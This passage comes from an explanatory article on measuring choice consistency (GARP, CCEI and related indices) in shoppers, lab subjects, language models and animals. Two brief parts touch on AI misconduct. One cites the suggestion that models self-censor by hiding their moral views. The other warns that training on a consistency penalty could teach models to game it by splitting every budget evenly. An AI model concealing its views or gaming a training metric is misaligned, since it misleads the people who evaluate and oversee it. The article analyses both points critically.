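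Averaging hides much of this. When each model's 12 sets were averaged, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test. Gemini's average passed the mixture test although none of its 12 sets did. Averaging can turn failures into a pass, but it can't turn passes into a failure, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. A ranking fitted to pooled answers may therefore describe none of the individual conditions.

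### Asking for several choices together

To distinguish changing rankings from real cycles, researchers need to know which answers occur together. Suppose a chooser picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three and A over C one time in three, and a researcher asks about the first two pairs in the same session. If the chooser switches among the three rankings in the voting example, it will pick both A over B and B over C one third of the time, because only the ranking ABC gives both choices. It will pick both two thirds of the time under the mixture of two opposite cycles, and four ninths of the time if its answers are independent of each other.

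Language models answer most test questions in separate prompts, so the answers are always independent and researchers can't make this comparison. Putting all the questions in one conversation would link the answers, but the model could then see its earlier choices and try to be consistent with them.

A better design would have the model write a short statement of how it will decide, then copy that statement into a separate prompt for each pair. If the model has several rankings, answers that follow the same statement should fit one ranking, and different statements should lead to different rankings. If its preferences are cyclic, the same cycle should appear under most statements. If it has a single ranking but answers with some noise, the statement should make little difference, and cycles in the majority answers should disappear as more answers are collected. However, writing a statement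 might give the model a ranking that it does not use when it answers immediately.

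## How large are inconsistencies in people's spending choices?

A cycle among three choices shows that no ranking fits them, but not how much the inconsistency matters, since the chooser may barely care which of the three options they get. Spending choices involve prices, so researchers can express an inconsistency as a share of the money spent. Each spending choice also reveals more about preferences, because someone who buys one basket of goods passes over every other basket they could have afforded.

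### What a purchase reveals

Suppose apples cost $2 and bananas cost $1 on Monday, and a shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 bananas. A basket of 2 apples and 4 bananas would have cost $8, leaving $2 for more fruit, so the purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket the shopper bought. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 bananas. Monday's basket would have cost $8, so this purchase reveals the opposite preference.

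Buying basket A reveals a preference for A over basket B if B cost no more at the time, and a strict preference if B cost less. GARP rules out any chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. It allows a cycle in which each basket, when bought, cost the same as the next, because the shopper may be indifferent among them.

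Anyone who maximizes a utility function that rises with the quantity of each good must satisfy GARP. Utility could never rise along such a chain, yet the last basket would have to be better than the first. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function of this kind explains all of them. The proof, as Dziewulski and colleagues present it, assigns two numbers to each purchase t. One is the utility of the basket, uₜ, and the other is a positive value for an extra dollar at the time, λₜ. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

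$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

The last term, pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ), is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t at the prices of purchase t. So if basket s was cheaper, it must have a lower utility than basket t, and if it was more expensive, its utility can be higher by at most what the extra money was worth.

The fruit shopper's purchases make this impossible. Tuesday's basket would have been $2 cheaper on Monday, so it must have the lower utility, but Monday's basket would have been $2 cheaper on Tuesday, so it must have the lower utility too. When there are no such cycles, suitable numbers always exist, and they give a utility function directly:

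$$U(x)=\min_t\left[u_t+\lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\right]$$

Each purchase sets an upper limit on the utility of every basket, and a basket's utility under U is the lowest of its limits. Any basket the shopper could have afforded at purchase t has a limit of uₜ or less, so the basket they bought was at least as good.

Suppose the shopper had instead bought 2 apples and 6 bananas on Monday, and 6 apples and 2 bananas on Tuesday. Each basket cost $10 and would have cost $14 on the other day, so neither purchase shows which basket the shopper prefers. We can set the utility of both baskets to 0 and the value of a dollar to 1 on both days. The utility of a apples and b bananas is then the smaller of 2a + b − 10 and a + 2b − 10, and each purchase gives the highest utility available for $10 that day.

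We have to assume that more is better, because otherwise we could explain any purchases by supposing that the shopper is indifferent between all baskets.

### Measuring the size of a violation

People who make many purchases usually violate GARP at least once, so researchers also measure how far their choices are from satisfying it. *Relaxed Optimization* (2020) describes Afriat's CCEI as by far the most widely used index. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that would have cost at most e times what the person spent. The CCEI is the highest e at which the violations disappear.

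For the fruit shopper, setting e to 0.9 lowers the threshold from $10 to $9. The other basket costs $8, so both strict preferences remain. At 0.8 the threshold is $8, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, which means some utility function makes each purchase at least as good as any basket that cost up to 80 percent as much. We can think of the shopper as wasting up to a fifth of the budget, or as unable to notice differences smaller than that.

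The money pump index puts the same violation in terms of what a trader could gain from it. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine someone who buys each basket at the prices of the other day and sells it to the shopper at the prices the shopper paid. The trader pays $8 for each basket and receives $10. As a share of the shopper's spending, the profit is

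$$\frac{(10-8)+(10-8)}{10+10}=\frac{4}{20}=0.2$$

The trader is fictional, and the index doesn't depend on whether anyone could really make this profit.

The Houtman-Maks index is simpler. It is the largest share of the choices that together satisfy GARP. The fruit shopper scores 0.5, since either purchase is consistent on its own. It works for any kind of choice, with or without prices, but it counts a one-cent inconsistency the same as a large one. Dean and Martin therefore developed a minimum cost index, first in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (2011) and then in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (2016). This index is the minimum cost of discarding enough revealed preferences to remove all cycles, divided by total spending. Discarding a preference for a $10 basket over an $8 one costs $2.

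The table compares the fruit shopper with two hypothetical shoppers from Dean and Martin's 2011 paper. All three spend $10 twice. Higher scores mean more consistency on the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index, but less consistency on the other two measures.

| Shopper | What the other basket would have cost | CCEI | Money pump | Houtman-Maks | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit shopper | $8 and $8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
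| Shopper A | $8 and $7 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Shopper B | $8 and $9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The CCEI is the same for shopper A as for the fruit shopper because it depends only on the step in the cycle where the next basket would have saved the smallest share of the money spent. The money pump index adds up the savings from every step. Echenique and colleagues give an example in which the two measures differ greatly. With one choice of numbers, the first two purchases in a three-step cycle cost 10 cents each, as much as the next basket would have cost. The third costs $1, when the next basket would have cost 1 cent. The CCEI is 1, because the slightest tolerance removes the two ties, but the trader could extract 99 cents of the $1.20 spent.

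Such extreme disagreements seem to be rare in practice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, computed all four indices for 1,055 people and found an average correlation of about 0.8 between them.

### Comparing people with random choosers

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose a shopper picks a point at random on each of the two fruit budgets. Monday's basket would have been cheaper on Tuesday only if it contains more than 3⅓ apples, and Tuesday's basket would have been cheaper on Monday only if it contains more than 3⅓ bananas. Each of these happens a third of the time. A violation of GARP requires both, so a random shopper passes eight times in nine.

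Some pairs of budgets can't produce a violation. If the shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, the old budget lies entirely inside the new one. A basket that uses up the new budget was unaffordable under the old one, so the two choices can't be inconsistent.

Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate random choosers on the same budgets the participants faced and report the share who violate GARP, which is called the power of the test. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) lists the power of several earlier experiments. It was 49 percent for one with three goods and seven budgets and 99 percent for one with eight goods and twenty budgets, so the second was much harder to pass by chance.

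A test with high power against random choice may still miss other kinds of inconsistency. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper who makes ten consistent purchases with a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. They show how many purchases are enough to detect a departure of a given size from utility maximization, if the shopper's demand changes smoothly with prices. The calculation requires a limit on how sharply demand can change, and researchers rarely know that limit.

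### High scores in the laboratory

Andreoni and Miller tested whether generosity can be consistent by having 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. A token might be worth one point to the student and two to the stranger, or the reverse, so the price of giving varied. Most students faced eight budgets and some faced eleven, and the experimenters carried out one of the decisions for real money.

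Only 18 students violated GARP. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation. Only three students had a CCEI below 0.95, and the lowest score was 0.83. By comparison, random choosers would have violated GARP 78 percent of the time with eight budgets and 95 percent of the time with eleven.

However, many of the students could pass the GARP test without weighing anything up. Forty kept every token, 25 always gave both people equal payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. These rules exactly fit the choices of 43 percent of the students. Ties aside, anyone who follows one of them will satisfy GARP on any set of budgets.

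In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), Choi, Fisman and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which 93 students and staff at Berkeley divided money between two accounts on 50 different budgets. The computer picked one account at random, and the participant received only the money in that account. Each budget appeared as a line on the screen, and participants clicked on the line to choose a division. The lines crossed often, which gave participants many opportunities to be inconsistent. Researchers have since given similar budget tasks to language models.

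Dean and Martin report that 83 percent of these participants violated GARP, and Chen and colleagues report an average CCEI of 0.937 for the same choices. Fifty budgets make 1,225 pairs, so even a careful person is likely to contradict themselves somewhere, but the contradictions were usually small. The failure rate alone would make these participants look much less consistent than Andreoni and Miller's students, although much of the difference comes from the number of questions.

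A high score means that a single utility function comes close to explaining the choices, but that function need not satisfy expected utility. One participant in Choi and colleagues' experiment put everything in the cheaper account when the prices were far apart but divided the tokens almost equally when the prices were close. The first habit suggests indifference to risk, while the second suggests extreme caution. Choi and colleagues explain such choices with a utility function that gives special weight to a guaranteed payoff, and they estimate that over half of the participants had preferences of this kind.

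A perfect score also doesn't show that the choices were sensible. A participant who puts everything in the first account, whatever the prices, never violates GARP, because a utility function that puts almost all its weight on that account explains every choice. But if the two accounts are equally likely to pay and tokens in the second cost half as much, the participant could have doubled the prize at the same odds by choosing the second. Dziewulski and colleagues use a similar example to show that even a single purchase can be wasteful while satisfying GARP, and they describe a stricter version of the axiom that rules out such purchases.

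### Supermarket data and the problem of many goods

Echenique and colleagues looked for the same inconsistencies in checkout records of food purchases by 494 households in a Midwestern city from 1991 to 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. About four out of five households (396) violated GARP. But the median household had only two or three violations, and the average money pump index was about 6 percent, or roughly $13 of a monthly food bill of $213.

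Some of these violations may come from errors in the price data. The researchers used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. When the researchers assumed errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, none of the violations was large enough to reject utility maximization. When they assumed errors only a fifth as large, about 5 percent of the violations became significant. Their test is biased toward finding no significant violations, so these results are better evidence that the violations were small than that the households were consistent.

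When the researchers simulated households that divided their spending at random among the same products, only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. Real households were about a hundred times more likely to violate it, even though random choices would be expected to be less consistent.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Let A be the share of all possible ways of spending the budgets that satisfy GARP. If the number of purchases is fixed and there are K goods, then

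$$A \ge 1 - C e^{-cK}$$

where C and c are positive constants that do not depend on K. The share of spending patterns that violate GARP therefore shrinks exponentially as goods are added. The theorem assumes that relative prices stay within fixed limits and continue to differ across goods.

The proof uses the fact that any cycle has at least one step where prices were higher on average, relative to the budget, at the first purchase than at the second. The shopper could have afforded the second basket at the first prices only if that basket consisted mostly of goods that were relatively cheap then. Someone who divides their money at random among many goods almost never buys such a lopsided basket, just as someone who flips a coin many times almost never gets nearly all heads. In Crawford and Tian's illustration with two budgets, 82 percent of possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two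 goods and 95 percent when there are three.

Simulations suggest that people choosing at random would often pass consistency tests at realistic scales. With ten purchases and price variation like that in Denver grocery data, more than 90 percent of random choosers pass when there are nine or more goods. Collecting more data helps only to a limited extent, since 95 percent pass even with 50 purchases when there are 20 goods.

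Real shoppers can still fail because they buy a few favorite brands rather than spreading their money evenly over everything in the store. This is probably why Echenique and colleagues found so many more violations in real purchases than in their simulations. The theorem is a reason to distrust both a pass in data with many goods and the use of uniform random spending as a benchmark for such data. Andreoni and Miller tried another benchmark, in which simulated people copy choices at random from real participants. It made only a modest difference in their two-good experiment, where 76 percent of simulated people had violations on eight budgets, compared with 78 percent under uniform random spending.

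Researchers can restore some of the test's power by sorting goods into groups and requiring consistency within each group as well as overall. In a simulation with 24 goods and ten purchases, almost every random chooser satisfied ordinary GARP. At most 73 percent passed when Crawford and Tian also required consistency within three groups of eight goods, and at most 7 percent passed with six groups of four. This stricter test assumes that a shopper's preferences among the goods in one group don't depend on what they buy from other groups. A shopper who wants more milk when they buy cereal could therefore fail it without being inconsistent.

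Dean and Martin studied 977 Denver households over two years. To remove every cycle, they had to discard revealed preferences worth an average of 0.16 percent of a household's spending. For simulated random choosers on the same budgets, the figure was only 0.45 percent, so the households' inconsistency was small in money terms but still about a third of what random choice would produce. Dean and Martin conclude that the households were only moderately more consistent than random choosers.

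Researchers also pooled the purchases of 30 households as if one shopper had made them. Removing the cycles then cost about 12 percent of spending, compared with 8 percent for a pool of random choosers. Because households want different things, their combined choices can look less consistent than random ones, even when each household is close to consistent.

### Does a person's consistency carry over?

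Economists often use consistency scores to measure how well people make decisions, and relate these scores to education and wealth. This makes most sense if people who are consistent in one setting are also consistent in others. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer divided money between two risky accounts on 22 budgets, and the researchers compared the consistency of these choices with that of the customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. Using only two categories of goods avoided most of the problem that Crawford and Tian describe.

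The average CCEI was almost the same in the experiment (0.941) as in the supermarket (0.946). But individuals' scores in the two settings were essentially uncorrelated, both on the CCEI and on the other three indices.

The similar averages are also misleading because a CCEI of about 0.94 was much easier to get by chance in the supermarket than in the experiment. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets fixed and shuffled that person's spending shares among them up to 10,000 times. They classed someone as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real choices. By this test, 77 percent of people were approximate maximizers in the experiment but only 23 percent were in the supermarket.

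Within each setting, customers' scores were somewhat correlated. In a second experiment, 302 customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and another person, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. In the supermarket, the correlations between scores from different years were only 0.11 to 0.19.

These low correlations limit how much we can conclude from finding no link between the two settings. If a person's supermarket score in one period barely predicts their score in another, it can't strongly predict anything else. If the reliability is 0.15 for the supermarket score and 0.4 for the experimental one, even a perfect relationship between the underlying traits would produce a correlation of only about 0.25 (the square root of 0.15 × 0.4). With 1,055 people, the researchers would easily have detected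 a correlation of that size, so a very strong relationship between the traits is unlikely, but a weaker one could have gone undetected.

Supermarket budgets are hard to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues calculate the price of meat by dividing what a customer would have paid at shelf prices by the weight they bought, so a customer who switches to a better cut appears to face a higher price. But the main result held when they used the same monthly prices for everyone. People's tastes also shift. Purchases in spring were harder to reconcile with those in fall and winter than expected by chance, and customers seemed to favor vegetables more in spring. Depending on how prices change, a shopper who wants different food in different seasons can violate GARP over a full year even if their purchases within each season are perfectly consistent.

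## Do language models spend a budget consistently?

Researchers have given language models much the same budget tasks as people, and the models often score higher. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first such study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but later studies copied the design.

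Chen and colleagues told the model to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two things. Each test had 25 questions, and the amount a point would buy changed from question to question. In the four versions of the test, the model divided its points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out; between money today and money in a month; between itself and a stranger; or between meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

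They also tried two changes of format. One restated the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" without changing the budgets. The other replaced the free choice with a list of eleven options on the budget line. The table gives the average CCEI scores.

| Task | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
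| Delay | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard format, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no GARP violations, while 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers had at least one. The model ran at temperature 0, which made its answers nearly deterministic, so the 100 runs are closer to one chooser tested many times than to 100 different people.

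Restating the prices lowered the language models' scores, even though a chooser with one utility function would pick the same basket either way. It also lowered people's scores, but by less.

### Newer models and other formats

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. In their standard format, they asked the 25 questions one at a time in a single conversation. They also tried putting all 25 in one prompt, and offering 21 options instead of a free choice.

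| Model | Risk: standard | Risk: one prompt | Risk: options | Sharing: standard | Sharing: one prompt | Sharing: options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

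In comparable experiments, people have averaged between 0.881 and 0.980 for risk and between 0.860 and 0.967 for sharing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored above both ranges in every format. The two small models did about as well as people or better in the standard format, but fell well below the human range for risk when asked all the questions at once.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models 14 personas, which varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None changed the scores significantly. But Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, found that expert roles such as economist or biotechnology expert made GARP violations more common. The two studies used different prompts, which may be why their results differ.

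### High scores from simple rules

Someone who puts 50 points on each good every time, without looking at the prices, gets a perfect CCEI on any set of budgets. Spending half the budget on each good buys the basket with the largest product of the two quantities, so the utility function A × B explains every choice. An economist who saw only the data could conclude that this person carefully trades one good off against the other, even though they gave the same answer all 25 times.

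Chen and colleagues did check whether the model's choices were "simply clustered at the corners or in certain areas", by correlating the ratio of the two quantities with the ratio of the two prices. The correlation was between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT-3.5, depending on the task, and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people, so the model seemed to respond to prices more reliably than people did. But the fixed split gives a correlation of exactly −1 even though the chooser ignores prices, because the same 50 points buy twice as much meat when its price halves.

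The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted point to a different rule for GPT-3.5. In all four tasks, the fitted function weighs the two goods almost equally and leads to the same choices as

$$U = A^{\rho} + B^{\rho}$$

Let r be the number of units that a point buys. A chooser who maximizes this function divides the points s in the ratio

$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = \left(\frac{r_A}{r_B}\right)^{\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

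When ρ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the chooser divides the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, 75 points go to meat and 25 to tomatoes. The fitted values of ρ for GPT-3.5 were 0.49 for risk, 0.47 for delay, 0.52 for sharing and 0.49 for food. People's values ranged from 0.33 to 0.98, and people gave more weight to themselves than to a stranger.

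These are averages over many choices, so they don't prove that the model followed the rule. Still, it would be odd for a chooser to have the same preferences about gambling, waiting, generosity and tomatoes. A simpler explanation is that the model habitually divides points in proportion to the numbers in the question, which would also produce a perfect CCEI.

The same habit might explain part of the trouble with restated prices. In the restated example, a unit of meat costs a third of a point and a unit of tomatoes costs 1 point. A model that still divides its points in proportion to the numbers it sees will put 25 points on meat and 75 on tomatoes, and get 75 units of each. The quantities will be equal whatever the prices are, so they won't correlate with prices. The actual correlations were −0.05 for risk, −0.12 for delay, 0.27 for sharing and −0.50 for food, so this explanation fits risk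 and delay best. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model defaulted to the midpoint because "50-50 split" is a common phrase. If that means 50 points on each good, it can't be the main cause, because the scores would have been perfect.

Wang and colleagues compare their models' scores with those of people and of random choosers, but a model that follows a fixed rule would also easily beat random choice. Their other experiments give some reason to suspect that the models follow such rules. When GPT-4o could share $100 with another player, it gave away exactly $50 in all 100 runs. DeepSeek-V3 consistently contributed half of its money to a common fund and consistently opened half of the boxes in a game where each opened box adds to the prize but one hides a bomb. These two models have the highest CCEI scores. In a Federal Reserve study, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) also found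 that most models favor equal splits in such games, and that hiding the social context changes their choices.

A badly designed score can even rank a model that follows a fixed rule above one that chooses sensibly. *PyGAAMAS*, a research project on how language models behave in simple games, reports perfect CCEI scores for GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3 and scores as low as 0.15 for one version of DeepSeek-R1. According to the project's description, the calculation uses the return on each point as if it were the price. Suppose one asset returns $0.80 per point and the other $0.50, and the returns are then swapped. A model that puts all 100 points in the better asset earns $80 both times. The calculation treats this as spending $80 each time when the basket chosen the other time would have cost $50, and gives a score of 0.625. A model that always splits its points evenly scores 1. The low scores may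 therefore come from models that were choosing the more profitable asset.

Andreoni and Miller dealt with the problem in people by counting how many students followed each of three simple rules exactly, and researchers could easily do the same for language models. They could also offer a model two accounts that both pay out for certain, so that anyone who wants more money should put every point in the account with the better rate. A model that split its points evenly or in proportion to the rates would still have a perfect CCEI but would earn less than it could have.

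### Turning a moral survey into a budget

Survey answers have no prices, so GARP normally can't apply to them. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, created prices by requiring a model to agree less with some statements in order to agree more with another. The model rates five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They are about whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings, to let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient, to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society, to risk harm to a few people to save many, and to restrict autonomy for the general welfare.

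In each round, the model picks one option from a list of 100, and each option is a complete set of five answers. In one kind of round, every option satisfies

$$2q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5 = 12$$

where q₁ is the answer to the first statement, and so on. The model could therefore answer 2 to everything, or 0 to the first statement and 3 to the rest, or 4 to the first and 1 to the rest. One more point of agreement with the first statement costs two points of agreement elsewhere. Other rounds double the price of a different statement, or count some of the answers down from 5, so that disagreement is what uses up the budget. There are 32 ways of choosing which answers to count down and five sets of prices, which makes 160 rounds.

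A model whose ideal answer is 3 does not want to give a 5, so the usual assumption that more is better fails here. To handle this, Seror first asked each model to answer without a budget. If a round's budget was large enough to reach those answers, Seror reversed the direction of counting for all five statements so that the ideal was always out of reach.

Each list was a random sample of the possible answers, so it might leave out the option a model preferred, which could force even a perfectly consistent model to contradict itself. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seror tested the 39 models in October 2024, and two of them, Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored higher than at least 99 percent of the random choosers. Five more scored higher than at least 95 percent: a preview version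 of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B. Mistral Large and the standard Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than at least 90 percent but fewer than 95 percent.

The other 30 models were not clearly different from random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would still have passed at the 5 percent level. Seven passed, which is well above that, so some of the models were probably responding to the content of the statements, but one or two of the seven may have passed by luck. The scores were also low, and the weakest of the seven had a CCEI of 0.333. Seror warns against reading much into this number because the short lists lower it.

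Unlike the budget studies, this design can detect some mechanical rules. Several models answered "Option 1" in every round, which counts as random choice because the options came in random order. But a model could still pass by following a rule based on content, such as always picking the option closest to the middle of the scale, and it would look as if it had stable moral preferences. For the seven models that passed, Seror's estimates of the ideal answers lie between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5.

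Random choice should also produce estimates near the midpoint, since the lists are roughly centered on it. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five statements when it had no budget, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror mentions self-censorship as a possible reason, suggesting that models hide some of their moral views. But noisy choices would create the same gap, and this was one of the smallest models in the study.

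### Tests on 2026 models

In November 2026, *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* tested language models with menus instead of budgets. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from 8,807 menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches, including every possible pair and triple. The paper measured how far each model's choice rates were from the nearest mixture of rankings, the kind that Regenwetter and colleagues tested in people. DeepSeek V4 Flash's choice rates were closer than GPT-6 Luna's. A model can't do well on this test by splitting a budget evenly, because it has to choose a single watch, but a model that always chose the cheapest watch would fit a ranking perfectly.

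Realistic shopping is still hard for models, for reasons that may have little to do with preferences. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) gives AI agents a shopping request, a budget and a set of coupons, some of which can't be combined. The best of 22 configurations succeeded on 61.2 percent of 291 tasks. The agents had particular trouble meeting requirements that covered several items and choosing between coupons. Researchers running a GARP test in a setting like this would need to separate inconsistent preferences from failures to work out what the budget allows.

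### Training models to be consistent

Most training methods need someone to say which answers are good. A consistency score needs only the model's own answers, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to use it in training. A program would generate budgets, have the model spend them and calculate the CCEI. Training would then push the model to reduce the penalty

$$1 - \text{CCEI}$$

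By Afriat's theorem, if the answers satisfy GARP, no further test of the same answers could show that they are inconsistent with utility maximization.

Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index because it changes smoothly when the model moves a little money from one good to another, while the money pump index can jump. The CCEI can miss violations that depend on exact ties in cost, but Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur if the program draws prices at random from a continuous range. The program could also describe the same budget in several ways within one batch, so that the model is penalized if its choices change with the wording. That would target the weakness Chen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

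The proposal includes no training experiment, and an obvious danger is that the model would learn the rule of thumb. The easiest way to bring the penalty to zero is to split every budget evenly, however the question describes it, and adding more budgets would never expose this. Andrews accepts that a coherent model could have any utility function, including a terrible one, and wants the penalty to supplement other training signals. Those signals would have to stop the model from ignoring prices, because the penalty does not discourage this.

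Andrews also suggests that the penalty would have more effect in settings richer than Chen and colleagues' two goods. Adding many goods would weaken it, by Crawford and Tian's theorem, because even random choices would then usually satisfy GARP. Adding more budgets would help, but the CCEI of a whole batch depends on a single comparison between two baskets, so most of the model's choices would not affect the penalty at any one step.

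Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also object that the penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to decide how much weight to give it. They cite evidence from 2022 that people's CCEI scores depend heavily on how researchers design the test. Their alternative is to put consistency into the training data.

They used Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers and is not a language model. First they simulated 50,000 shoppers, each of whom divided a budget among three goods 50 times. For each purchase, the program drew a random division of the money and kept it only if the shopper's whole history still satisfied GARP. They trained the model on these histories, then had it predict the choices of 154 real people who had divided money among three assets in an earlier experiment. Its input was each person's first 35 choices and the prices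 that person would face next.

Training reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual baskets by 31 percent for the next choice, and by 17 to 18 percent over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. This happened even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. Over ten choices, the predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for the other 33.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from the simulated shoppers satisfying GARP. Chronos-2's earlier training data may not have included people with a fixed budget who buy less of one good when they buy more of another. Training on any simulated shoppers who spent exactly their budget, even inconsistent ones, could have taught it this pattern. Aguiar and Kashaev compare the trained model with the original and with random guesses, but not with a model trained on random shoppers who face the same prices, so the improvement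 could come from learning about budgets rather than consistent preferences.

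## Does consistent choice require intelligence? Evidence from animals

Consistent choice doesn't always take much thought. Someone who splits every budget in half between two goods satisfies GARP without looking at prices. Experiments show that even simple animals can choose consistently, and that fairly clever ones can be inconsistent.

Researchers can't tell a bird what its options are, so the bird has to learn them by trying them. They usually offer the same two foods dozens of times and swap their positions, so that a habit of going left isn't mistaken for a preference. The most informative experiments use foods that differ in two ways, such as a larger meal that takes longer to arrive or lies in a more dangerous place, because if the foods differed only in size, any animal that moved toward the larger one would be consistent. The animal's choices are revealed preferences in the full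 sense, because it gets what it chooses.

### Rats and monkeys on a budget

In the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave rats a limited number of lever presses to divide between root beer and Collins mix. The researchers then reduced the amount of one drink that each press delivered, and gave the rat just enough extra presses to get its old combination. A rat that now chose more of that drink than before would violate GARP, because its new combination would have taken fewer presses than its old one before the change. The rats generally shifted toward the other drink instead.

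Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported a similar result in 2006 for capuchin monkeys, which had learned to trade tokens for food. But the way a trade was presented also affected the monkeys' choices, which a budget test alone would not have detected. They preferred a trader who showed them one piece of apple and sometimes added a second over a trader who showed them two and sometimes took one away, although both gave the same amount on average. In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* (2014), seven monkeys had no significant preference between two brands of food until one became cheaper. Each monkey then chose the cheaper brand between 70 and 98 percent of the time.

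*Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017) is the most thorough test of this kind. Two rhesus monkeys chose between bundles of two drinks, with bars on a screen showing the amount of each. The researchers kept one bundle fixed. In the second bundle, they added 0.1 ml of one drink and varied the amount of the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. One monkey would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice.

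By repeating this procedure, the researchers found 921 points of indifference. Bundles that a monkey liked equally lay on smooth curves, and the curves for better and worse bundles did not cross, as a single ranking requires. In the most demanding tests of transitivity, the average rate of violations ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 percent of trials. An index modeled on the CCEI ranged from 0.83 to 1. Adding a third bundle to a pair did not change which of the original two the monkeys preferred. The fitted curves predicted new points of indifference to within 0.02 to 0.04 ml on average. The experiment used only two monkeys, and they had several months of practice, so it does not show how consistently monkeys usually choose.

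Monkeys are less consistent about gambles. The three monkeys in *Risky choice* (2022) rarely reversed a preference outright, but the strength of their preferences changed in ways that violate independence, about as often and as much as people's do. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) also found that the two species made comparable choices.

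### Jays, bees and hummingbirds

Gray jays hide hundreds of food items a day to store for the winter. In the autumn of 1997, the biologist Thomas Waite offered raisins inside wire-mesh tubes to 12 wild jays in Ontario. Going deeper into a tube presumably felt more dangerous to the birds. Option A was one raisin 28 cm into a tube, B was two raisins at 42 cm, and C was three raisins at 56 cm. Each bird chose between each pair of options 50 times.

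All 12 birds chose A over B and B over C more often than not, at average rates of 71 and 82 percent. But they chose A over C only 48 percent of the time, and every bird violated strong stochastic transitivity. A rule like the one Tversky's employer uses would produce this pattern. A jay might take the nearer portion of food unless the farther portion is much larger. One extra raisin wouldn't be worth the danger, but two sometimes would be.

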